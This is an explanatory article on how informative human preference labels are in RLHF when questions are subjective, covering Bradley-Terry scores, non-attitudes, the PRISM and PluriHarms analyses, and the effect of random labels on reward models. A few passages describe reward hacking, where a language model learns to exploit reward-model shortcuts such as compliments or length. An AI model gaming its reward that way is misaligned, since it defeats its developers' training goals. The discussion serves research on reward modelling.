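# Measuring How Informative Human Feedback Is on Subjective Questions

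## What preference data records when no answer is correct

AI developers train language models partly on human judgements. A person marks the better of two responses to the same request, and training shifts the model towards the kind of response that people marked. Sometimes one response is right and the other is wrong, as when only one of them adds up a bill correctly. Often, though, the question is subjective, such as which of two wedding toasts is funnier. Sincere and competent people can differ on such a question, and there is no answer key, or "ground truth", to check their answers against. Their feedback is informative if it depends on what they think of the responses they compared. Researchers who try to measure this want to know whether the same answers could have come from people who were not judging at all.

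Chen, Kong and Lu (2021), in *Equal Affection or Random Selection*, illustrate the difficulty with two survey questions: "dog or cat?" and "realism or liberalism?" Both can split a group of respondents 50/50. With dogs and cats, everybody understands the question and half the group happens to like cats better. With realism and liberalism, the respondents may have no idea what the words refer to and pick one at random. The counts are the same, yet the pet answers reveal people's tastes and the answers about realism reveal nothing. A lopsided count is easier to read. If 80% of respondents choose the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A over its rival Panda Express, blind guessing is a poor explanation, because guesses between two options come out near even. (That reasoning assumes that the guessers do not copy one another, or lean the same way for some irrelevant reason.)

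### How a choice becomes a training signal

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour, and the system learns by trial and error to raise its score. For many goals nobody knows how to write that rule, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the goal from people's reactions instead. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace its modern form to two groups that in 2011 independently proposed inferring goals from feedback such as comparisons. Part of RLHF's appeal is that people find it much easier to react to an attempt than to demonstrate a good one.

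*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the language model. The developer starts with a prompt, say a request for a toast at a sister's wedding, and has the language model write two responses. An annotator, a person whose judgements serve as training data, picks one. The developer records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, and many such records make up preference data. The developer then uses this data to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Training pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses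 more likely. No annotator needs to read these new responses, so whatever the reward model learned from the annotators' choices, good or bad, shapes the language model's training. Some newer methods use the same kind of record but skip the reward model and directly raise the probability of the chosen responses.

Preference data records which response an annotator chose, but not why or how much they cared. In an example from Casper and colleagues, type A responses are always worth 1 to the annotator. Type B responses are worth 10, but the annotator notices their value only 40% of the time and otherwise rates them 0. Comparisons will favour A 60% of the time, even though the annotator's own valuations of B average 4.

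### Where developers still use human preferences

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. For mathematics or code, a program can check the final answer or run the tests, which gives a verifiable reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible, because a program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, while a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that training can exploit. The guide reserves learned reward models for tasks that no program can check, such as open-ended helpfulness. AI feedback can also supply the reward for these tasks. In one version, described in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a language model judges each criterion in an explicit rubric, and the results are combined into a single reward. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*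 (2026) describes a system that rewards correctness on tasks with accessible ground truth and uses a learned preference model, plus penalties for unwanted behaviour, for open-ended generation.

People still choose between responses as part of that mixture. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) lists human-preference data among the materials for the later stages of training. The evidence for the company's open-weight Gemma models is less direct. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes reward models trained on human feedback, used alongside code execution and mathematics with known answers, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach.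 Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes how customers can also tune models on pairs of responses, for "subjective user preferences" that are hard to define with specific labels. The method directly raises the probability of preferred responses.

These documents show that the practice continues, but they do not quantify its share of the training signal. Not every developer mentions it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) refers to data that vendors and experienced professionals created and to user interactions with products such as ChatGPT. It does not mention preference comparisons, but this omission does not show whether OpenAI used them.

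### What an even split does to the scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assigns each response a score s and ties the difference between two scores to the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

The same formula, solved for the scores, reads:

s(A) − s(B) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

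Only the difference between the two scores matters, since adding 5 to both doesn't change any prediction. If 80% of annotators prefer A, the difference is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If they split evenly, it is ln(0.5/0.5) = ln 1 = 0. An even split gives 0 whether the question is "dog or cat?" or "realism or liberalism?", because the calculation uses only the share of annotators who prefer A.

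Training on these labels also fails to distinguish disagreement from guessing. Suppose a share p of the labels for some pair favours A, and the reward model's scores imply a probability q that A is preferred. The standard training loss for that pair is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q equals p. At an even split the minimum is ln 2, about 0.69, whether the annotators were divided or guessing, so a developer can't tell from the loss which it was. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the general version in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* However the preference shares in the data arose, training on the Bradley-Terry loss brings the predicted shares as close to them as the scores allow, with more weight on pairs that come up more often.

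When each annotator answers once, the labels alone cannot show whether annotators have divided preferences or are answering at random, even with more labels or a better formula. If 1,000 annotators are drawn at random from a population in which half prefer dogs, each label has a 50% chance of being "dog". The same is true if 1,000 annotators toss coins. In both cases the number of "dog" labels will typically be within about 16 of 500, and the two processes produce statistically identical data.

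Near-even splits are common enough that it matters what causes them. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 report reproduces a June 2026 leaderboard from Arena, a site where people vote blind between two models' responses. Claude Fable 5 led with a rating of 1508, and Gemma 4 31B had 1451. Elo ratings like these use the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, and a 57-point gap means that voters would prefer Fable's response about 58% of the time, excluding ties. That could reflect a modest, sincere lean across the voters, or 16% of them could all prefer Fable while the other 84% vote at random.

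The right response to an even split depends on its cause. If people like different things, a developer might have the model ask the user or adapt to each one. If they guessed, the developer should find annotators who understand the question, or drop the question. A score difference of zero doesn't distinguish these cases. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard pipeline assumes that each person holds a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the labels recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. An annotator asked "realism or liberalism?" may have no preference to capture, and survey researchers call answers given without one non-attitudes.

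### Quality control without an answer key

Survey companies and developers often check paid workers with questions whose answers they already know. Chen and colleagues did this in their surveys about athletes and comedians. One question described a box with 8 red balls and 12 blue ones and asked for the chance of drawing a blue ball. Respondents who passed received a flat fee. Such a question catches people who click without reading, but not someone who reads carefully, works out 60%, and then has to choose between two basketball players she has never heard of. Some respondents may well have faced this problem, since only 215 of the 656 in the athlete survey reported that they often watch sports.

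A developer would need an answer key to check the subjective answers themselves, and any key would reflect somebody's taste. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI, in a pipeline it described in 2022, selected annotators for agreement with its researchers' judgements. Such a filter raises accuracy on arithmetic, but on wedding toasts it favours people who share the researchers' sense of humour and removes honest dissenters along with careless annotators.

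Agreement among annotators is a weak substitute for a correct answer. Casper and colleagues cite rates between 63% and 77% from three well-known projects, counting agreement between annotators and between annotators and researchers. Random choices between two options would agree half the time, so these rates reflect more than guessing, but the remaining 23% to 37% of cases could be due to carelessness, sincere difference or both. Current methods mostly treat disagreement as noise. Ghafouri and colleagues add that developers filter out or downweight the items with the most disagreement. Such filtering would discard both "dog or cat?" and "realism or liberalism?".

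The finished reward model offers no independent test either. Developers generally build one only where they do not know the true reward, so they usually judge it indirectly, by using it to train a language model and asking people how they like the results. Because the training and the evaluation both rely on human approval, they will tend to share the same errors.

A single answer of "dog" cannot be checked, because it looks the same whether the person prefers dogs or pressed a button at random. Answers from a group provide more evidence. A sincere choice is usually related to something else about the person, such as their history, their other answers or their beliefs about what other people like, while a random choice is not. Researchers can therefore collect a second piece of information and test whether it is related to the choice. Chen and colleagues asked each respondent what percentage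 of people would choose a given option, and used the answers to build a group metric called f-variety. Measures of this sort describe the group and do not identify which members guessed.

### Independence, total variation distance and mutual information

Putting a number on such a connection takes three ideas from probability. Suppose that 100 people answer "dog or cat?" and also say whether they have ever owned a dog. The figures are invented:

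| | Has owned a dog | Has never owned a dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses dog | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Chooses cat | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Two variables are independent if knowing one does not change the probabilities of the other, which means P(X = x and Y = y) = P(X = x) × P(Y = y) for every combination of values. Half the people in the table chose "dog" and half have owned one, so if choice and ownership were independent, each of the four inner cells would hold 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the group, or 25 people. If people chose by tossing a coin, the counts would be close to that. In the actual table, two cells hold 35 people and two hold 15, so choice and ownership are not independent, even though the choices split 50/50.

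Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are, as half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For the restaurant question, the distance between an 80/20 split and the 50/50 split of pure guessing is ½ × (|0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5|) = 0.3, so 30 people in every 100 would have to change their answer to turn one split into the other. For "dog or cat?", the distance between the choices alone and pure guessing is 0, but the distance from the independent pattern over the four cells of the table is ½ × (4 × 0.10) = 0.2.

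Mutual information expresses the same kind of connection as an amount of knowledge, namely how much one variable reveals about the other. Its formula is

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log₂( P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) )

where the sum runs over all the cells. Each cell contributes its share of the group times the logarithm of the ratio between that share and the share under independence. The two large cells contribute 0.35 × log₂(0.35/0.25) each and the two small ones 0.15 × log₂(0.15/0.25) each, and the total is about 0.12 bits. The scale runs from 0, when the variables are independent, to 1 bit in this example, when everyone who has owned a dog chooses "dog" and everyone else chooses "cat". Chen and colleagues describe mutual information as a distance too, from the observed distribution to one in which the variables are independent.

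A low value does not by itself show that a group was guessing. If the survey had asked about eye colour instead of dog ownership, sincere pet lovers would probably have scored close to zero, so the second piece of information has to be related to people's real preferences. Small samples cause the opposite error, in which a group with no opinions scores above zero. If a hundred people answer by tossing coins, they will rarely land on exactly 25 per cell. If chance gives them 28 and 22 in the top row and 23 and 27 in the bottom one, the total variation distance from independence is 0.05.

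## Answers that express no stable preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many answers in preference data express no stable preference, and that developers should look for these answers before deciding how to combine annotators' labels. They distinguish four kinds of answer. A non-attitude is an answer an annotator gives only because the task requires one, such as a blind pick between "realism" and "liberalism". A constructed preference is a judgement the annotator forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so different wording might have changed it. A measurement artefact reflects a fault in the process, as when an annotator misunderstands the scale. A genuine preference reflects the annotator's own values or tastes, and should usually stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded.

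Ghafouri and colleagues would drop or downweight non-attitudes, improve the questions that lead people to construct preferences on the spot, and fix the tasks that produce artefacts. They would train on genuine preferences, even when they conflict.

### The behavioural science behind the categories

The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea of a non-attitude. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side twice, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random. This would happen if 30% of people held a fixed view and 70% guessed, because half of the guessers would match their earlier answer by chance (30% + 35% = 65%).

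Converse found that answers four years apart were about as similar as answers two years apart, which is consistent with a mixture of fixed views and guesses. If people had gradually changed their minds between interviews, the answers four years apart would have been less similar. Other political scientists have since attributed part of the instability to vague questions, which would make that part a fault of the survey more than of the respondents.

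People sometimes answer questions on which they have no view. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the survey researcher Jon Krosnick's explanation that they want to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Krosnick's 1991 work on "satisficing" adds effort as a reason. When a good answer takes work, some respondents settle for an adequate one by taking the first acceptable option, agreeing with any statement they are given, or choosing at random. An annotator comparing long responses for an hour faces much the same temptation.

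Paul Slovic's 1995 paper "The Construction of Preference" deals with people who do engage with the question but have no existing ranking of the options. In experiments that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. People also choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is described as a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate.

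A constructed preference still carries some information. If an annotator chooses response A in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible. Training on her choices becomes a problem when they vary with something the model should not learn, such as which response came first.

### Why consistency checks miss differing readings of "helpful"

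Asking annotators the same question again can expose unstable answers, but it is a poor way to detect that they understand the question differently. Suppose a user writes that he has just lost his job. One response lists the benefits he can claim and the other consoles him. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative picks the list, and one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive picks the consolation. Both have real preferences and would each repeat their answer next week, or under any paraphrase that kept the word "helpful", even though they are answering different questions.

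Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits, call this a failure of measurement invariance. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest detecting it by interviewing annotators about how they read the criteria, or by testing whether an item works differently for different groups. Adapting the model to each user makes sense when tastes differ, but when annotators disagree about what "helpful" means, the developer should first write a clearer instruction.

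### Repeated ratings in PRISM

To find out how often annotators contradict themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues needed data in which one person had judged nearly the same thing twice. Preference datasets seldom contain such repeats, but PRISM has some by accident. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Most of them then held live conversations with language models, 8,011 in all. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the annotator rated every response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The top-rated model then continued the conversation and offered two responses per turn, which the annotator also rated.

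Ghafouri and colleagues used software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, and counted a pair as inconsistent if one annotator's scores differed by 15 points or more. Of 683 similar pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. They then kept only the inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical, which left 44, with an average gap of 35 points. They classified these by hand:

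| Class | Cases | An example | Ratings by one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A correct explanation of the rules on burying a geocache | 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A non-committal reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A response agreeing with a statement about people who lead insurrections | 63 and 85 |

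In the most striking case, an annotator said "Hello", the model greeted her and offered to help, and she rated this same reply 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to think of a preference that would explain all three scores. (Three ratings form three pairs, so this one person may account for three of the 44 cases.)

The 20% figure is less reliable than it looks. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had the same prompt but only 65 also had the same response, and an annotator can reasonably give different scores to different responses. An appendix to the paper counts 43,933 similar pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. The most likely explanation is that this larger pool was matched on prompts alone, in which case the 55% mostly reflects differences between responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which also analyses PRISM, finds that one person's ratings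 of the responses to an opening message typically span 52 points.

The 44 identical repeats avoid that problem, but Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent, so they cannot be used to estimate how common inconsistency is. Kirk and colleagues provide a rough base rate from a separate set of 44 cases, in which an annotator's opening message drew word-for-word identical responses, usually from two versions of the same model. The annotator's scores for the identical responses differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. Where different people had rated the same response to the same message, the mean gap between the highest and lowest scores was 35. Three people who asked whether God exists and got the reply "yes" rated it 71, 17 and 17. On this evidence, most of the disagreement between annotators is not random slider noise, though the same-person gaps probably understate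 that noise, since the identical responses usually appeared together and people could match their scores.

The same doubt applies to the repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues describe as separate occasions. Different models answered each opening message, so two identical responses from one model must come either from two conversations or from a single later turn. Several of the published examples, such as a thank-you for advice and a question about changing the topic, plainly come from the middle of a conversation. The annotator probably saw the two copies side by side and may have thought she had to pick one. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that PRISM annotators gave the responses they chose 81.7 on average and the others 54.1. Much of that gap must reflect quality, but it also suggests that annotators tend to score the winner well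 above the rest. An annotator who gave the same "you're welcome" scores of 100 and 50 may have been following that habit, which would make the difference an artefact of the interface.

The classification depends heavily on judgement. The coders considered the type of content, the quality of the response, the spread of the scores, whether several criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it. The type of content almost determined the result. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes, as were 7 of the 8 factual cases and none of the other 18. So the 57% mostly reflects how many of the repeats were small talk or factual questions. Ghafouri and colleagues take the strong association as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but it would also arise if the coders had assumed that nobody has preferences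 about greetings. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores, and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

The sample also provides little evidence about their larger worry, that people lack stable preferences on the value-laden questions that matter most for alignment. Only 4 of the 44 cases involved such content, and the coders classed none of them as non-attitudes. There is little danger in a reward model failing to learn reliable preferences about minor matters, such as how to say hello.

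### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

The second dataset is more relevant to that worry. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to imagine an AI assistant giving a helpful and accurate answer to each of 150 requests, and to rate how harmful the request was from 0 to 100. They chose mostly borderline requests. Everyone rated each request only once, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for different requests with similar meanings instead of repeats. They found seven pairs and judged that the requests in three of them were essentially the same, in different words.

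On those three pairs, 70.8% of the ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues regard gaps like this as constructed preferences that depend on surface wording.

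In the four other pairs, one request seemed clearly worse. In 7.9% of cases, an annotator rated the worse request as less harmful by more than 15 points. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The paper treats these reversals as likely non-attitudes, since even someone who weighs harms unusually should rate the more graphic version as more harmful, but it notes that an annotator could have misread the scale.

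With only three equivalent pairs, the result depends heavily on whether they really are equivalent. One request asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while its partner asks for "detailed steps" and contains no such reassurance. Ghafouri and colleagues say elsewhere that a stated safety purpose should lower a harm rating, and they apply that rule to a pair about self-injury, but not to this one. Annotators as a group also rated the first version of the reactor request 15 points more harmful on average, so they may have noticed a real difference, perhaps that ignoring alarms sounds more like sabotage. These two pairs produced nearly all the large gaps (24% of annotators on the reactor pair and 22% on the security pair, against 5% on a pair about Goldman Sachs executives). The result shows that rephrasing a request can change its harm rating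 a lot, but not how often annotators would contradict themselves on an identical request.

### Does filtering improve the data or change whose views count?

If some annotators have less stable preferences than others, a developer could leave them out. Ghafouri and colleagues examined what that would do to the PluriHarms ratings. They grouped the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme:

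inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of her ratings drawn at random

A low ratio means an annotator rates requests on the same theme alike. A ratio near 1 means grouping by theme makes no difference, which the paper interprets as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Annotators with below-median ratios rated content about 13 points more harmful than those above the median, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and her average harm rating was −0.65. The less consistent annotators were therefore more permissive as a group, which random noise alone would not explain.

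But this ratio does not measure whether anyone gives the same answer twice. Five requests about self-harm might range from a prevention question to a demand for instructions. An annotator who rates all five at 90 has a variance of 0 and counts as perfectly consistent. One who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has a variance of 800, and if her other ratings are equally spread out, her ratio is 1. Yet she may have read each request carefully and may give the same ratings tomorrow. Li and colleagues built the dataset to vary in harmfulness, so attentive annotators have good reason to spread their ratings within a theme. It would then be unsurprising that people who distinguish between requests give lower ratings on average than people who object to a whole topic.

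Ghafouri and colleagues' headline result is that filtering out high-inconsistency annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests, but the paper's appendix suggests a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, with 50 as the cutoff for "harmful". Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11 (7.3%). Only the sum of the two comes close to 18.6%, and nobody would apply both filters at once. Most of the requests were borderline by design, so removing half the annotators at random would probably flip some verdicts too, but the paper doesn't give that comparison.

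These results show that filtering changes the verdicts, but not that it improves them. There is no answer key for how harmful a borderline request is, and this filter removes people who lean towards permissiveness. A reward model trained on the remaining ratings would learn a stricter standard, and the developer might believe she had removed only noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics and psychological traits predict almost none of the variation in the ratio, so the filter would not single out a demographic group. Those traits do slightly predict the harm ratings themselves. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators gave lower ratings, and that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ones.

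There is also evidence that individual ratings carry information that an average loses. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a language model, one annotator's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict her ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it learned from the group's mean ratings. Part of the improvement may come from learning whether an annotator favours the high end of the slider, but random answers would not have helped. If the less consistent half of the annotators were as predictable as the rest, removing them would be hard to justify.

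The case for filtering is stronger when annotators have actually rated the same responses twice. If an annotator's second ratings, made a week later, are unrelated to her first, dropping her ratings of that kind of content loses little information, whatever her politics. Even then, the useful test is whether a reward model trained on the filtered data better predicts the judgements of a broad group of people whose ratings were not used in training. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting improves reward models.

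### Objections and replies

Inattention is a simpler explanation for many of these inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. This variation is weaker evidence than it seems. Annotators were far more consistent on the Goldman Sachs pair than on the reactor pair, but both Goldman Sachs requests averaged 6 out of 100, and even a hurried reader can put two harmless questions at the bottom of a scale. One would also expect attention to lapse on greetings in particular. Although inattentive answers and non-attitudes are equally useless for training, better pay or shorter sessions might fix inattention but would not fix non-attitudes.

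Another objection is that repeating items uses money that could buy new labels. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that for 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. They advise showing at least 20 other items before repeating one, so that annotators don't answer from memory, and including an "unsure" option for people with no view. These measures can flag people whose answers look random, but separating non-attitudes from constructed preferences also requires reworded items. Checking whether annotators interpret "helpful" differently takes interviews or comparisons between groups, which Ghafouri and colleagues expect to add 50% or more to the cost.

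Ghafouri and colleagues think the strongest objection is that statisticians already have tools for unreliable labels. A Bradley-Terry model, for example, can include a reliability parameter for each annotator or extra terms for difficult items. They reply first that errors which lean towards permissiveness don't fit a standard noise model, but this argument relies on the inconsistency ratio and so has the same problems. Their second reply, which is more convincing, is that even if a model estimated that 30% of the labels on a question were unreliable, the developer would still not know whether to drop the question, reword it or explain the scale better.

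## How random answers change what a reward model learns

If a developer leaves random answers in the training data, the reward model will usually still put responses in the right order, but the differences between their scores will be too small. Let p be the share of sincere annotators who prefer response A to response B, and let e be the random-answer rate, the share of labels that come from a coin flip. Sincere labels favour A at the rate p and coin flips favour it half the time, so the share of all labels that favour A is

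p′ = (1 − e)p + e/2

If 80% of annotators sincerely prefer A to B and 40% of the labels are coin flips, the expected share of labels favoring A is p′ = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.68. The difference between the Bradley-Terry scores then falls from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75.

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − e)(p − ½). Guessing therefore multiplies A's lead over an even split by 1 − e, which here reduces it from 30 percentage points to 18. A stays ahead unless every label is a guess, but a smaller lead takes more labels to detect. With n labels, the share that favours A typically varies by about 0.5/√n by chance. For the lead to be twice that size, the developer needs about 11 labels if nobody guesses and about 31 if 40% of the labels are guesses. In general, guessing multiplies the number of labels she needs by about 1/(1 − e)², which is 2.8 here.

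This arithmetic assumes that guessers choose independently, and more labels won't correct errors that annotators share.

### Why the damage is uneven

If guessing shrank every score difference in the same proportion, a developer could easily compensate. Training usually includes a penalty that keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point, and she could offset uniformly smaller rewards with a smaller penalty. But strong preferences lose more than weak ones. With a random-answer rate of 40%, the figures are:

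| Sincere share for A | Share of labels for A | Score difference without guessing | Score difference with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 77% | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Even a unanimous preference would look like an 80/20 split.

This compression can reverse the ranking of two responses that nobody compares directly. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer wedding toast A to toast C, 80% prefer B to D, and 80% prefer D to C. Sincere labels put A 2.94 points above C and B 2.77 points above C (the sum of two gaps of about 1.39). With 40% guessing, A's lead over C falls to 1.21 but B's falls only to 1.51, so B now ranks above A.

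Annotators also probably guess more on some topics than on others. For example, they may judge tone easily but know little law. Suppose that when two responses differ only in tone, 80% of annotators prefer the warmer one. When two responses differ only in legal accuracy, 80% of sincere annotators prefer the accurate one, but 40% of the labels are guesses. Without the guesses, warmth and accuracy would each add 1.39 points to a response's score, so a warm response with a legal mistake would score the same as a cold, correct one. With the guesses, accuracy adds only 0.75. If the points are additive, the reward model scores the warm response 0.63 higher and predicts that 65% of people would prefer it. A language model trained on these scores would learn to sacrifice accuracy for warmth, and changing the drift penalty would not correct the relative weight of the two.

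### Experiments with random and flipped labels

Some researchers add noise to preference data by replacing a share of the labels with random ones, and others by flipping a share to the opposite answer. A flip rate f gives p′ = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p), which is the dilution formula with e = 2f. A 30% flip rate therefore has the same effect as a 60% random-answer rate, because a random answer matches the sincere one half the time. A 50% flip rate removes all the information from the labels.

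*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested random labels on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people compared pairs of responses on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The researchers replaced between 25% and 100% of the training labels with random draws from the seven levels, trained a reward model on each version, and measured each model's accuracy on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Each benchmark item pairs a better response with a worse one, and the reward model is right if it scores the better one higher. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

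| Random labels | RewardBench average | RewardBench safety | RewardBench hard chat | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.843 | 0.897 | 0.728 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.885 | 0.678 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.878 | 0.636 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.743 | 0.548 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.441 | 0.452 |

Reward model accuracy falls surprisingly little when random labels replace real ones. Replacing three-quarters of the labels lowered the RewardBench score by 12 points, and accuracy came close to chance only when all the labels were random. This fits the dilution formula, since the response that most sincere annotators prefer is still more likely to be chosen on each pair, and the model can combine evidence from thousands of pairs. Safety scores barely changed until more than half the labels were random, perhaps because people agree more strongly about unsafe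 responses.

The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. In a milder test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one level up or down, which never reverses a preference. The RewardBench average was 0.808 when they moved 75% of the labels and 0.846 when they moved all of them. More noise should not raise the score, so gaps of about four points can apparently arise by chance, and the drop to 0.804 at 25% random labels is no bigger than that. The original annotators may also have guessed on some questions, so even the "none added" condition may contain random answers.

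Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained one reward model on unaltered labels and another on labels of which they had flipped 30%, then used each to train a language model. The language model trained with the clean reward model won 74.3% of its comparisons, and the other won 48.7%. GPT-4 presumably judged each response against a reference answer, as it did in their other tests. They also tracked quality during training with a separate, larger reward model that stood in for a human expert. Quality kept improving under the clean reward model, but under the noisy one it began to fall late in training, while the language model drifted further from its starting point.

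### Why accuracy can hold up while the language model gets worse

Random answers can reduce a reward model's benchmark accuracy much less than a 26-percentage-point loss in win rate would suggest. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, accuracy on RewardBench fell only from 66.5% with no flips to 65.8% with 20% and 64.4% with 40%, which is equivalent to 80% random answers. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from HH-RLHF itself fell further, from 68.1% to 60.0%. The drop also depends on the dataset, and a model that starts with lower accuracy has less room to fall. With Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated collection, RewardBench accuracy fell from 83.9% to 60.6%.

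Part of the explanation is that test accuracy measures only whether the better response scores higher, while training also depends on how much higher it scores. The reward model that undervalues legal accuracy would score 100% on a test whose pairs differ only in tone or only in legal accuracy, since it orders every such pair correctly. It goes wrong when a language model has to trade legal accuracy against tone.

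Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* that accuracy and output quality can diverge in this way. They trained language models on pairs of responses with known differences in quality. One version of their method beat the nearest alternative by about 8 points on test accuracy because it got more close calls right, although it got more clear-cut cases wrong. Another version, trained on strong preferences more often, was less accurate but generated better responses. They did not add random answers, but random answers compress strong preferences the most, and an accuracy score would not reveal this compression.

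The other reason is that training pushes the language model towards responses that score well. A benchmark tests the reward model on a fixed set of responses, but a language model in training keeps generating new ones. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives higher scores to responses that end with a compliment, and this error decides only 1 in 100 test pairs. Correcting it would raise accuracy by at most one percentage point, but a language model trained on the uncorrected scores can learn to end every response with a compliment.

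Random labels make such errors more likely. If an unusual phrase appears in one response of each of ten guessed comparisons, the response with the phrase will win at least eight of them about 5% of the time. If the labels were sincere, the model could often attribute those wins to the real merits of the responses, but guessed wins have no such explanation, so a flexible model may learn to reward the phrase. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, similarly blame noisy, varied annotations combined with neural networks' tendency to learn shortcuts such as length and style.

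The evidence for this account is incomplete because Zhang and colleagues measured win rates at a 30% flip rate and RewardBench accuracy at 20% and 40%, in separate experiments. Both quality measures in the language-model test also relied on AI judges. Still, a developer who checks only benchmark accuracy could miss much of the damage.

### What published noise rates measure

How much noise real datasets contain is much less certain. In 2024, Yang Gao, Dana Alon and Donald Metzler published estimates for five datasets that ranged from 15% to 42%, and later papers often repeat them. A more recent set comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*:

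| Dataset | Source of the labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

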